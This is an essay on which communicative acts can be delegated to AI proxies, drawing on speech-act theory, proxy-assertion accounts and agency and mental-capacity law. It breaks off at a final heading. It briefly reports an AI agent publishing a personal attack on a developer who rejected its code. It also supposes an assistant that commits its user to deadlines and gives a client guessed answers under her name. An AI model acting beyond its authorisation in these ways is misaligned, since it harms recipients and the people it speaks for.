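# Which communicative acts should not be delegated to an AI proxy

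## What it means for an AI to speak for someone

A person delegates a communicative act when someone or something else performs it in that person's name. Secretaries, lawyers and ambassadors have long done this for others, and AI systems now write, and sometimes send, emails and other messages for their users. Many of these messages only pass on information, and few readers care who wrote them. But people also use messages to apologise, promise, consent, console or accept blame, and they disagree about whether such a message still achieves its purpose when a machine produces it. The hardest case is the *AI proxy*, a system that composes and sends messages in a person's name without the person approving each one. The person it speaks for is the *principal*.

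The study of such systems is young. In 2020 Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined the field as communication between people in which an AI system acts for one of them by changing, adding to or writing that person's messages. That same year Lee (2020), in *Speech acts redux*, described voice assistants as machines for taking commands, which people did not trust to write a long email. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, imagine Maya, a team lead with an AI version of herself built from her emails, documents and meeting transcripts. It drafts her replies, attends her low-priority meetings, and commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. Whether Maya has promised to meet those deadlines depends on what promising is.

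### What is said, what is done and what results

The usual starting point is a set of lectures that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave at Harvard in 1955, published after his death as *How To Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin pointed to sentences that people use to perform an act, whereas philosophers had tended to assume that sentences serve to describe something, truly or falsely. For example, someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet. Philosophers now call such acts *speech acts*, and Austin came to think that simply stating something is one too.

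He separated three things that a speaker does with a single utterance. Suppose Nadia has missed a meeting, and her colleague Tom receives this email from her:

> I'm sorry I missed Thursday's review. I'll send you my comments by Monday.

The *locutionary act* is saying these words with a definite meaning, so that "I" refers to Nadia and "Thursday's review" to a particular meeting. The *illocutionary act* is what Nadia does in saying them, which is to apologise and to promise. The *perlocutionary act* is what she brings about by saying them. Perhaps Tom stops being annoyed and stops looking for another reviewer. As a rough test, Austin noted that a speaker can spell out the illocutionary act in a formula ("I warn you that...", "I promise that...") but cannot do the same for the perlocutionary act, since nobody convinces anyone by saying "I convince you that...".

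An utterance is a promise rather than, say, a prediction because of its *force*, which the wording alone does not determine. "I'll send you my comments by Monday" could be a promise or a forecast by someone who knows her own habits.

An AI system can produce the words, and they can affect Tom no matter who typed them. The dispute over AI proxies is about whether Nadia has performed the act that people normally perform by saying those words.

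### Misfires and abuses

Performing a speech act requires more than saying the right words. Philosophers call the other requirements the act's *felicity conditions*, and Austin listed six, in three pairs. There must be an accepted procedure for performing the act with words, and the people and circumstances must suit it. The participants must carry out the procedure correctly and completely. If the procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the speaker must have them and must afterwards behave accordingly.

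A breach of any of the first four conditions produces a *misfire*, meaning that the intended act does not take place. If the purser conducts a shipboard wedding that only the captain may conduct, nobody gets married. If a passer-by smashes the bottle on the bow and names the ship the *Mr. Stalin*, the ship does not get that name. A breach of either of the last two conditions produces an *abuse*, in which the act takes place but is hollow. A man who promises with no intention of keeping his word has still promised. Austin thinks a woman who feels no sympathy should not offer condolences, but if she does, her act is "not void".

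Austin held that an insincere promise is still a promise, on the rule that "our word is our bond". If a promise were an inward event that the words merely report, any cheat could claim he had never promised because he hadn't meant what he said.

The most common complaint about a machine-sent condolence is that nobody felt anything, but on Austin's scheme this shows only that the condolence was hollow. Anyone who thinks it void has to show that the wrong person spoke, that the procedure was left unfinished, or perhaps that the principal did not act at all. The last is a serious possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the case of a man who says in his sleep that he hereby promises to climb the Eiffel Tower. He has not made a promise, even though his sentence is flawless.

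The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)* recounts the philosopher Peter Strawson's objection that convention explains less than Austin thought. Convention may explain christenings and bets, but whether words count as an entreaty, for example, depends largely on the speaker's situation, manner and intention. If Strawson is right, a message that no person meant as an apology has a weaker claim to be one than an insincere apology, whose speaker at least intends to apologise. When an AI proxy writes the email, Nadia may be sorry and yet never have intended to apologise to Tom on this occasion, because she does not know that the email exists.

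### Five classes of speech act

John Searle thought his teacher Austin's classification confused verbs with acts. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, he sorted acts mainly by their purpose, and also by the state of mind each one expresses, called its *sincerity condition*. A speaker expresses that state even when she lacks it, which is why "I promise to come but I don't intend to" sounds odd.

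| Class | What the speaker does | Example | State expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives (assertions) | Commits herself to something's being true | "The review starts at ten." | Belief |
| Directives | Tries to get the hearer to do something | "Please send me the slides." | Desire |
| Commissives | Commits herself to a future action | "I'll send you my comments by Monday." | Intention |
| Expressives | Expresses a feeling or attitude about something she takes as given | "I'm sorry I missed the review." | Varies: regret, gratitude, sympathy, pleasure |
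| Declarations | Makes something so by declaring it | "I resign." | Usually none |

These differences bear on delegation, though Searle was not writing about it. Nadia may already believe that the review starts at ten, so a proxy that tells Tom the time expresses a belief she holds. But she intends to deliver comments by a particular Monday only if she has decided to, so if the proxy picked the date, she had no such intention for it to express. Similarly, she cannot regret missing a meeting until she realises that she missed it.

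Searle held that nearly all declarations depend on an institution outside language, such as a court, a church or an employer, and on the speaker's position within it. He required no particular state of mind for them, except for rulings like a judge's verdict or an umpire's call, which also express belief. So whether a proxy can resign for Nadia depends on her employer's rules and hardly at all on her state of mind.

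### Four degrees of involvement

"The AI wrote it" can describe very different arrangements. In *Delegating Before Learning*, Ren and Cho (2026) interviewed twelve students about the messages they send at university. The students used AI with 62 of 80 groups of recipients that involved teaching or administrative staff, but with only 6 of 30 groups of peers. They described five roles for AI, ranging from correcting spelling to acting as a "deliberator" that works out the message and writes it. Ren and Cho observe that somewhere along that range, the student starts checking the system's writing instead of having the system check theirs.

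Their range ends with the student sending the message. It helps to distinguish four degrees so that systems that send messages themselves are included. Nadia's email can have the same wording in all four.

**Correcting.** Nadia writes both sentences, and the assistant fixes a misspelling and a missing apostrophe. She decided to apologise, decided on Monday, and chose the words.

**Drafting.** Nadia types "apologise to Tom for missing the review, comments by Monday", and the assistant writes the email. She reads it, cuts a line about how deeply she values his time, and sends it. Most of the wording is the assistant's, but she has adopted it. If she sends the email unread, it no longer counts as drafting, even if the software calls it that.

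**Delivering.** The person decides what to say, and the AI handles the wording and timing. For example, on Wednesday Nadia suspects that a client call will run into Thursday's review, so she asks her AI assistant to tell Tom, if she misses it, that she's sorry and will send him her comments by Monday. On Thursday the assistant sends the email while she is still on the call.

**Acting as a proxy.** Nadia has given the assistant access to her inbox and calendar and told it to keep things running smoothly. The assistant detects that she was absent, decides an apology is appropriate, sees that she is free at the weekend, and emails Tom to apologize and offer her comments by Monday. Nadia learns of the email when Tom asks where the comments are.

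The share of text the machine writes is a poor guide to where a case belongs. In *delivering*, the message could use Nadia's exact words and she could still be absent when it is sent, while *drafting* may contain hardly a phrase of hers. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help in online mental health peer support, reports a similar finding. Users kept more of their authorship when the message's purpose came from them and they decided how to express it.

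Delivery, the middle of the range, is not quite neutral, even though it looks safe. In *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026), people in a face-to-face discussion specified points for a proxy to voice. One participant found that the suggested wordings made their point harder to express. The same participant saw the others gradually stop treating the proxy as a person, and took it personally because the opinion they were dismissing was the participant's own.

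The proxy degree also covers a wide range of systems. Bonagiri and colleagues separate a system's authority (what it may do for the person) from its autonomy (whether it starts tasks unprompted). A system that books meetings on request has a little authority and almost no autonomy. Maya's twin has plenty of both, and they argue that it should not move from drafting her emails to accepting contractual commitments without separate authorisation.

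### Void, worth less, or wrong

When people object to a delegated message, they may be making any of three complaints, and the complaints call for different evidence.

One view is that the act is void, so Nadia has neither apologised nor promised, and Tom holds a piece of text that resembles both. The remedy is for Nadia to do both herself. A void act can still do harm. Austin remarked that a married man who goes through a second wedding commits bigamy even though he fails to marry. Similarly, if Tom turned down another reviewer because of a promise Nadia never made, he still has no reviewer.

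Another complaint is that the act is valid but worth less to the person who receives it. Nadia did apologise, but Tom learns little about her from the apology. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) gave people apologising or blaming messages, with or without an AI label, and asked how strongly each one suggested a warm or a cold sender. People took the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's character. The scenarios were hypothetical, so it remains unclear how much a real Tom would mind. But senders also behave as though origin matters. The students in Ren and Cho's study checked whether generated emails looked like AI and whether they sounded like something the student would write.

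The remaining complaint is that the act is valid but wrongs someone. Tom may have a grievance if the email led him to believe that Nadia had thought about him when she had not. Nadia may also have a grievance against whoever built or configured the assistant if it committed her to working through the weekend. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr stresses that promises and assertions create commitments owed to particular people. So if Monday passes without comments, Tom has a claim that a bystander does not.

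One of these complaints can hold without the others. Ren and Cho think that heavy use of AI makes a student's email less personal, yet they say outright that the instructor is not wronged. An experiment showing that readers think less of AI-written apologies is good evidence of lost worth, but it does not by itself show that the apologies are void, since a less valued apology can still be an apology. However, Austin's first condition requires an *accepted* procedure, so if people came to refuse machine-sent apologies altogether, and not just to discount them, such apologies might begin to misfire. A judge reading an AI-written letter of remorse faces the same choice between refusing it and discounting it.

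### Barred to every proxy, or only to machines

Some acts cannot be delegated to anyone, however capable. Austin describes an anxious parent who answers for a child, "he promises, don't you Willy?", and points out that Willy must still say "I promise" himself. Other acts can be performed through another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a person may bequeath an object if she owns it or holds a power of attorney, though many legal systems are stricter about wills. Office assistants commit their managers to dates every day, and philosophers have a theory of spokespersons to explain how.

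One way to tell whether the obstacle is delegation itself or the use of an AI is to imagine giving the same instructions to a competent human assistant. If the act would still fail, the problem is delegating it, and no improvement in AI will help. If it would succeed, anyone who thinks a machine would fail has to say what the human contributed.

Austin held that only persons can perform actions, and that in a speech act whoever utters the words must be the one performing the act. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues more specifically that apologising requires first-person attitudes, agency and social standing, and that a chatbot does not acquire any of these by learning to produce the word "I" from human text. This argument is persuasive about a chatbot that apologises for its own mistakes, but less so about Nadia's email. A human assistant could pass on her apology without regretting anything,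 so a machine's lack of regret cannot be what disqualifies it from doing the same.

Löhr looks instead at who is responsible for the words. Several philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy whose owner is responsible for what it says. Löhr replies that people who talk with a chatbot cannot help treating the chatbot itself as the one that made the assertion or promise, although it does not seem able to take responsibility for either. We must then either deny that its output is real speech or widen the notion of responsibility, and he prefers to widen it. However, his main example is a household assistant that talks to its user in its own voice. Tom has an email with Nadia's name at the bottom, so he will hold Nadia responsible. A human assistant would add a second person to blame, since both Tom and Nadia could hold him responsible if he promised Monday without the authority to do so.

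Suppose a human assistant had noticed Nadia's absence and sent both sentences without being asked. The promise probably binds her, provided agreeing dates is part of his job, so an objection to a machine doing the same would have to rest on something like answerability. The apology is more doubtful, because Nadia does not yet know she has anything to be sorry for, and that is true whether a person or a program wrote to Tom.

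## When a proxy's words count as the person's own

Nadia's human assistant can bind her to Monday only if his words count as hers. In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig uses spokespersons to explain how that can happen. He opens with March 2017, when Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, replied that neither Obama nor any official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. A journalist then reported that Obama had denied the charge through his spokesperson, although only Lewis had spoken.

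### The arrangement behind a spokesperson

Lewis's words count as Obama's because people accept him as Obama's spokesperson, not because of anything in his voice. Ludwig compares the role of spokesperson to money. A $20 bill buys things only if people treat it as money, whereas a gun fires whatever people think of it. Similarly, the rules of chess fix how a rook moves but not which objects are rooks, so two players can use bottle caps as long as they agree on which caps are which.

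For Lewis's words to count as Obama's, four things must be in place:

1. Obama authorises Lewis to speak for him.
2. The people Obama wants to reach know that Lewis has this authority.
3. Both sides accept the general practice of speaking through a spokesperson, including some way of appointing one.
4. Lewis speaks in that role, and not as a private citizen.

The statement then commits Obama to his audience as though he had made it in person. They may rely on it and hold him to account if it is false.

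Obama need not be awake when his spokesman speaks, since Ludwig says the principal may be "asleep, unconscious, or dead". Unlike the man who promised in his sleep to climb the Eiffel Tower, Obama acted while awake to bring the words about, by appointing a spokesman and giving him a message. Ludwig likens the principal to a general, whose agency shows in what his army does. But Ludwig does not think Obama asserted anything in the ordinary sense, because asserting, like smiling, is something a person does without anyone else's help. "Asserted through his spokesperson" describes a different act, which people designed to have the same social effect.

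Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, divides any action by proxy into two events, the authorisation and the execution. Authorisation is necessary, but not everyone can give it. For example, someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it. Authorisation is also not enough, because the proxy must stay within the power the principal handed over.

On this view, delivery seems unproblematic, because Nadia did her part on Wednesday when she told the assistant what to say to Tom. It does not matter that she was on another call on Thursday. In the proxy case, her only instruction was to keep things running smoothly, so whether the assistant's words count as hers depends on how much that instruction covers.

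### Who is insincere when the statement is false

In an example Ludwig takes from the court case *Nixon v. Fitzgerald*, a White House spokesman said on President Nixon's behalf that nobody had put a certain decision about a Mr Fitzgerald before the president. Suppose this was false and both men knew it. Ludwig holds that Nixon would then be the insincere one, because nobody expects a spokesman to believe what he says for someone else. To be sincere, the spokesman must instead believe that he is saying what Nixon wants said. If he had made up the denial himself, he would have been insincere even if it was true.

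A spokesman can share the blame for a lie without being the liar, and Garcia-Godinez divides blame in this way. If a seller and an estate agent both know that a house is defective and sell it anyway, both are responsible for the sale.

By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that tells Tom when the review starts need not believe what it tells him, as long as Nadia does. When a machine's statements are deliberately misleading, people can usually trace the insincerity to its designers. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. The directions are insincere because of how the engineers designed the system, regardless of what happens inside it.

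An organisation can sincerely say something that none of its members believes. Ludwig describes a chess club that will meet at the library on Fridays if the place is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. The members vote on each point separately. Each point wins two thirds of the votes, but every member rejects one of the three, so no member thinks that the library meets all the conditions. The club can still sincerely announce that it does, because the members are jointly committed to acting on the result. A company or a town therefore does not need any particular person to believe what its machine tells the public, but Nadia, as an individual, must believe what her proxy says for it to be sincere.

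### When the spokesperson chooses the words

Lewis read out a prepared statement, but most spokespersons also answer questions, and the principal cannot have intended every sentence of their answers. The gist therefore counts as the principal's claim, while the details count as the spokesperson's. In 2015 Marie Harf, a spokeswoman for the US State Department, told a television interviewer that she thought there were "a few stages" to defeating the Islamic State group. Ludwig says that a reporter could fairly write that the administration claimed to have a plan in stages. The reporter could not write that the administration claimed that Harf thought so, although that is literally what she said.

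The principal may disavow anything that contradicts the instructions, and any detail more specific than the principal had in mind. In 2017 Trump's spokesman Sean Spicer said that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, and people did not take the administration to be committed to that claim. A principal may also adopt such a remark afterwards. Ludwig thinks that in many contexts silence is enough to adopt it, provided the principal clearly knows what the spokesperson said and has had a chance to object.

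In a footnote he allows for a stronger kind of proxy. A spokesperson who also has the authority to make policy can commit the principal to something the principal never intended, much as someone with a general power of attorney can.

Whether Nadia is bound by the Monday deadline depends on this footnote. If she authorized the assistant only to pass on her plans, she can disavow the deadline, because she had no such plan. If she also authorized it to make plans, she owes Tom his comments by Monday. "Keep things running smoothly" could mean either. Ludwig remarks that such vagueness is useful to principals, because they can later change their account of what they authorized. This hurts Tom, who has already stopped looking for another reviewer.

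### Speeding fines and RobotCop

The proxies so far have been people, but Nickel considered machines in 2013, when systems that generated language mostly produced things like driving directions. He noted that a mapping service could give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no person had ever considered. The content therefore comes from the system. But he thought it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion, so responsibility must lie with a person, a company, or nobody.

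Nickel's model is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa picks the brand and does the talking, but Bart is the one to ask why she bought it. Nickel saw that a less honest principal could exploit the separation between himself and his proxy. An airline-ticket seller whose system had missed a price rise might argue that the day's sales did not reflect its intentions and so did not bind it. Nickel expected law and institutional rules to settle part of the matter, which means that responsibility for artificial speech is partly for people to assign.

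Green and Michel argue in *What Might Machines Mean?* (*Minds and Machines*, 2022) that a machine acting as a proxy can itself perform speech acts. On a widely held view that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker must intend to affect the hearer, and must intend this to happen partly because the hearer recognises the intention, so many people hesitate to credit a machine with such complex intentions.

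Green and Michel reply that even human proxies need not intend their audience to recognise their intentions. If Missouri taxes income at 6 per cent, the state is committed to demanding $3,000 from anyone who earns $50,000, even before an official writes to them. An official who writes to tell a taxpayer that she still owes $198, and to warn her of a surcharge, puts such a commitment into words. He has some aim in writing, but she will feel informed and warned even if he does not care whether she recognises his intentions. He could also lie to her on the state's behalf by falsifying the figures, which is further evidence that the letter contains assertions.

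Green and Michel next replace the official with two imaginary machines. The simpler one, Traffic I, links speed cameras to a letter generator. A driver who did 100 km/h where the limit was 80 gets a letter from the municipality demanding €50, with a note that the letter is valid without a signature. Green and Michel doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it has goals only in the sense that an automated supermarket till does. The other machine, RobotCop, is a patrol robot that measures speeds, follows weather forecasts and traffic statistics, stops drivers and asks them about their circumstances. It then decides between a warning and a fine of up to €20. They think the best explanation of this behaviour would credit RobotCop with beliefs and objectives, though not with consciousness.

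Their argument, reworded, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some machines convey information in sentences as proxies for a principal, and what they convey falls within commitments that the principal already has.
2. A machine that does this performs a speech act. It has the objective of communicating something, but it does not need the further objective that Grice's followers require.
3. So some machines perform speech acts in this way.

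By "some machines" they meant machines that it was technologically possible to build, not any that they knew to exist.

The second premise is too broad. Traffic I conveys information as the municipality's proxy and within its commitments, so the premise implies that Traffic I performs speech acts, which Green and Michel doubt. They could restrict the premise to machines that have objectives, and use RobotCop to support the first premise as well. Whether any real machine then satisfies both premises depends on whether current systems have objectives in their sense.

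Several philosophers would deny that language models can perform speech acts, or would require more than having objectives. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that nothing can make an assertion unless the people it deals with can sanction it, and that language models cannot be sanctioned in this way. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, report Butlin and Viebahn's example of a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The complaints change what it does, but they are not sanctions, because losing credibility is not bad for the thermometer. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot learn causal relations and therefore cannot model other minds, which it holds is necessary for performing speech acts.

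Whether Traffic I itself asserted anything makes little difference to the driver who received its letter. He presumably owes the €50 either way, because the municipality set up the system and takes responsibility for its letters. Similarly, what matters to Tom is whether *Nadia* performed an act through the assistant, and she might have done so even if the assistant performed none. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions.

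Williams and Bayne are less comfortable with the idea. They object that an ordinary chatbot has no obvious principal, but this doesn't apply to an assistant that writes under Nadia's name. Their other objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is that a proxy who reads from a script is only a conduit, but one with freedom to interpret makes its own assertions about what the principal believes, and so needs whatever abilities assertion requires. This objection does apply to Nadia's assistant, because it picks her words and dates.

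More strictly, Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to be an agent that accepts the role, so a dog cannot be its owner's proxy. If the dog bites someone, the owner has to pay but has not bitten anyone. If AI systems are not agents either, Nadia is in roughly the same position with her assistant's emails. She may have to compensate Tom for any damage, but she has promised him nothing.

### Löhr's objection

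Löhr accepts the proxy model for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through a voice assistant and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology and the chocolate, and it would be silly to demand either from the assistant. He thinks the model fails for assistants that keep learning after people buy them.

Löhr imagines an Alexa 2.0 whose manual warns buyers to expect mistakes for a year or so while it adapts to them. A user tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technician finds no defect, cannot say why the oven stayed off, and points to the manual. Amazon has met its responsibility to sell a working product, but the user is complaining about that evening's dinner. A spoken commitment is made by one party to another, so the user wants to hold responsible whoever committed to turning on the oven, and neither Amazon nor its engineers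 did. Löhr therefore concludes that naming a legally responsible company does not close the gap in responsibility.

He relies heavily on the fact that nobody at Amazon controls or can predict what the assistant says. But control matters much less to whether someone has a commitment than to who is to blame for an accident. A shop that guarantees delivery by Friday owes delivery by Friday even if its van breaks down, and an employer who lets a human assistant agree dates is bound by them without knowing what the assistant is thinking. If Amazon had told customers that they could take Alexa's word as Amazon's own, it would be bound by what Alexa said even though Alexa learns, but Amazon tells them more or less the opposite in the manual.

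The gap in Löhr's example seems to arise because the principal has declined to stand behind its machine, which is the "nobody" Nickel warned about. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) take a compatible view, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

This reply answers only part of Löhr's objection. The user is owed an explanation as well as a remedy, but Amazon can refund the dinner without being able to explain what happened.

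### A question Nadia never considered

Cases where the assistant says something new are a harder test of both accounts. Suppose Nadia's company sells scheduling software, and a client, Priya, emails to ask whether the new version works with her old payroll system. Nadia has never thought about Priya's payroll system, but the assistant answers yes under Nadia's name. Priya then cancels her order for a replacement.

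If the company has published a list of compatible systems and Priya's is on it, the answer's novelty is harmless. The company was already committed to the claim, so the answer meets Green and Michel's condition, just as a fine can bind a driver no official has heard of. The answer also fits Ludwig's account, as long as Nadia authorised the assistant to tell clients what the company has published.

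But suppose there is no list, and the assistant inferred its answer from another customer's email. Green and Michel's argument then doesn't settle whether the answer is a speech act, because it gives only sufficient conditions for one and these are not met. On Ludwig's account, Nadia may disavow the answer unless she gave the assistant authority to settle such questions. Even if the software turns out to work, Priya has been misled about Nadia, because she took the email as Nadia's judgement when Nadia had not formed one. Priya might have kept her order if she had known she was relying on a guess.

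If the answer is false, nobody has lied. Nixon would have been insincere because he knew the truth and what the message said, whereas Nadia knew neither. A human assistant who guessed would at least be at fault for guessing. Garcia-Godinez holds that a proxy who exceeds its authority owes the principal compensation, although the principal may also be liable for poor supervision. An AI system cannot pay compensation, so the loss falls on Nadia, Priya, or one of the companies involved.

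Löhr's gap is narrower here than in the kitchen case, because Priya knows whom to write to. Nadia can look up what the assistant sent, and perhaps which email it relied on, but she cannot give her own reasons for saying yes. Once she has read the answer, she can adopt it by checking it and standing by it, or she can withdraw it. Until she does either, Priya has an answer that no person has accepted.

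This exposes a weakness in Ludwig's rule about silence. Silence endorses a statement only if the principal knows about it, so a principal who never reads her assistant's sent messages never endorses any of them, which gives her a reason not to look. A more reasonable rule would be that anyone who sets an assistant to answer clients takes on a duty to check what it tells them. Sparrow and Flenady warn against the opposite error of holding people responsible for claims they have not asserted. A duty to check is consistent with that warning, because Nadia would be at fault for failing to check rather than for making the claim.

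### Three checks before an assistant speaks

Based on these accounts, someone deciding what an assistant may send in her name can check whether she has authorised the message, whether the recipient knows about the arrangement, and whether the message stays within her existing commitments.

Authorisation has to cover the particular message, and broad instructions make it hard to tell whether it does. The problem extends to other systems if the assistant can hand tasks to them, since Garcia-Godinez notes that a proxy may appoint further proxies unless the principal's authorisation rules this out. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), from a Berlin institute for internet research, describes an AI agent that submitted code to an open-source project in February 2026 and published a personal attack on a developer who rejected it. An owner who had authorised the agent only to contribute code could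 disavow the attack, but it would still have smeared the developer. This check also fails to detect acts that a person has to perform herself. Nadia can authorise only what she could do herself, and she may not be able to authorise all of that.

Most AI-written email fails the check on what the recipient knows. Lewis referred to Obama by name, and Ludwig points out that if Lewis had said "neither I nor any official under me", "I" would have meant Lewis. When an AI proxy writes to Tom for Nadia, "I" refers to Nadia and the email is signed with her name, so Tom doesn't know that a spokesperson is involved. Cousens observes in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games* that people who receive a promise or a job offer by email can no longer be as confident that a human made it.

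Ludwig's conditions cannot be complete, because read strictly they imply that a concealed proxy has not committed Nadia at all. She could then escape her promises by hiding the machine that makes them, much like the cheat in Austin's lectures who says that he never meant his words. If she lets email go out as her own, Tom has good reason to treat it as hers, and a court might agree on the separate ground that she made the assistant appear to have authority. A "Written with AI" notice at the bottom of the email would help only a little, because Tom would learn that a machine was involved but not whether it was allowed to offer him Monday.

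The check on existing commitments is the most cautious of the three. It suits routine messages, such as those about opening hours, published prices or a deadline that Nadia has already accepted. It is too strict for promises, because a new promise creates a commitment that did not exist before, and human assistants make such promises for their managers every day. Nadia could loosen the check by setting limits in advance, as the police department does when it lets RobotCop choose any fine up to €20. For example, she might let the assistant offer colleagues any weekday at least a week away. An offer of a particular Tuesday would then fall within the limits she had set.

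The same check is too lax for apologies. Nadia may well owe Tom an apology, and in that sense an email apologising to him only carries out a commitment she already has. But she owes it to him to apologise herself, and Green and Michel doubt that their argument extends to acts that express a feeling.

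## Acts that the law requires a person to perform in person

Lawyers identified acts that no proxy can perform long before AI proxies existed. The general rule is that a person may do through an agent whatever she may lawfully do herself. Nadia can have someone else sell her car, sign her lease or file her tax return. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, makes an exception for non-delegable acts. Under section 3.04(3), an agent who performs such an act has not performed it for the principal. In Austin's terms, the act misfires, even if Nadia gave the agent written permission.

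Section 3.04(3) does not identify these acts. In *Personal Delegations*, Boni-Saenz (2013) points out that the drafters did not define "personal performance" and gave only the example of a lawyer who must read certain documents himself. Under the test in their official comment, a person may delegate an act if its legal consequences for her are the same whoever performs it. This is nearly circular, because whether the consequences are the same is what she wants to find out. The 1958 edition was slightly more informative, because it based the exceptions on public policy and on agreements with other people. If a client commissions a portrait from a particular painter, for example, the painter cannot have a friend paint it. The exceptions based on public policy are scattered across statutes and court decisions about particular acts.

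### Decisions that nobody may make for another person

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs decisions for people who cannot make them, perhaps because of dementia or a brain injury. A person can appoint an attorney in advance. Otherwise the Court of Protection can make the decision itself or appoint a deputy to do so. These substitutes can sell someone's house, choose where she lives and consent to surgery on her. But sections 27 and 29 exclude the following decisions:

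- consenting to marriage or a civil partnership
- consenting to sexual relations
- consenting to a divorce, or to the dissolution of a civil partnership, on the basis of two years' separation
- consenting to a child's placement for adoption, or to an adoption order
- discharging parental responsibilities, except those that concern a child's property
- giving consents under the fertility and embryology laws of 1990 and 2008
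- voting in a referendum or an election for public office

Section 28 also excludes compulsory psychiatric treatment. According to the official notes, *Excluded decisions*, this is because detained patients must always have the separate safeguards of the Mental Health Act, so the exclusion does not depend on the decision being too personal.

The entry on divorce is out of date. It refers to one of five "facts" that a spouse could use to prove that a marriage had broken down. Parliament abolished the facts in a 2020 reform that took full effect in April 2022. Miles, George and Harris-Short (2021), in *Family Law*, note that the reform came with amendments to other legislation. Ministers added more in *The Divorce, Dissolution and Separation Act 2020 (Consequential Amendments) Regulations 2022*, but these did not change the Mental Capacity Act. In July 2026 the Act therefore still excluded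 consent to a kind of divorce that nobody could newly apply for. The list does not mention applying for a divorce on someone's behalf.

Sections 27 and 29 both open with "Nothing in this Act permits a decision", so they only withhold a power that the Act might otherwise have given. They do not make it a crime to decide for someone, and they do not stop other laws from dealing with the matter. For example, if a birth parent lacks the capacity to consent to an adoption, the rules in adoption law for dispensing with consent apply, according to the notes. The adoption can then go ahead without the parent's consent, and neither an attorney nor the Court of Protection consents on the parent's behalf.

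The Act also applies only to people who lack capacity, so it does not determine whether Nadia may send someone else to cast her vote. British election law allows a voter who cannot get to the polling station to appoint a proxy and tell the proxy whom to vote for. But nobody may choose a candidate for a voter who is unable to choose.

### Who made the will

The Court of Protection may make a will for an adult who lacks capacity, but it may not authorise a deputy to make one.

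| Decision for a person who lacks capacity | Deputy | Court of Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting to surgery | Yes | Yes |
| Making a will | No | Yes |
| Consenting to an adoption order | No | No, but adoption law may dispense with consent |
| Consenting to marriage or sex | No | No |
| Voting | No | No |

American courts and legislatures have mostly treated making a will as too personal to delegate. Until 1998, the Uniform Probate Code, a model law for the states, let guardians make almost any financial decision for a person, but not make a will. Its drafters then allowed guardians to make wills with a court's approval, but Boni-Saenz reports that only five states had followed by 2013.

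In the Arkansas case *Estate of Garrett*, Joe Garrett signed a power of attorney for his brother Larry and approved a will about a week before he died. One daughter, who stood to receive two per cent of the assets, argued that Larry had really made the will. The court agreed that an agent cannot make a will, because only the principal can decide who inherits. But it upheld this will because Larry had only carried Joe's wishes from the hospital to the lawyer, as a "conduit or messenger".

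So the court asked who had made the decision rather than who had conveyed it. Who chose the words would presumably not have mattered either, since most people leave the wording of a will to a lawyer or a printed form. An AI assistant could draft or correct Nadia's will, or take her wishes to a lawyer, and the will would still be hers once she had signed it before witnesses, as long as she, and not the assistant, had decided who should inherit.

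The Mental Capacity Act similarly lets a person refuse a specified medical treatment in advance. If she later loses capacity, her refusal counts as though she had made it then. If the refusal could lead to her death, it must be written and witnessed, but somebody else may sign it in her presence and at her direction. The refusal does not apply if circumstances arise that she did not foresee and that would have affected her decision. The same condition would suit an assistant that delivers messages. For example, if Tom cancels Thursday's review, Nadia's instruction to apologise for missing it should lapse.

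Ludwig's spokesman could speak for a principal who had died, but a legal agent's authority ends once the agent learns of the death. A will is one way round this limit. But Boni-Saenz doubts that the special rule for wills achieves much, because Americans can authorise an agent to set up a trust or change who benefits from a life insurance policy. Either can change who receives property after the principal's death, much as a new will would.

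### Weddings and shareholders' meetings

Marriage is the first item on the English list, but some legal systems allow people to marry by proxy. In Montana, someone who cannot attend her wedding may authorise another person in writing to stand in for her, and the officiant must be satisfied that she has consented. Catholic canon law requires the authorisation to name her intended spouse. If she revokes it before the ceremony, the marriage is invalid even if the stand-in does not know. In both systems, the stand-in says the vows but does not choose the spouse, just as Larry Garrett did not choose his brother's heirs.

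Shareholder voting is a broader exception, because the proxy may also decide how to vote. An ordinary agent's authority ends when the agent learns that the principal has revoked it, but the American Law Institute recognises proxies that the shareholder cannot revoke. For example, a borrower who pledges shares as security for a loan can give the lender an irrevocable proxy to vote them, as legislation may allow. The lender can then vote against the borrower's wishes until the borrower repays the loan. The proxy survives even if the borrower loses mental capacity.

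This arrangement is tolerable because a share vote protects an investment, and people can sell the vote along with the share. A citizen's vote is not property, and a lender who could cast a borrower's ballot until the borrower repaid the loan would in effect have bought the vote.

### Protection from abuse

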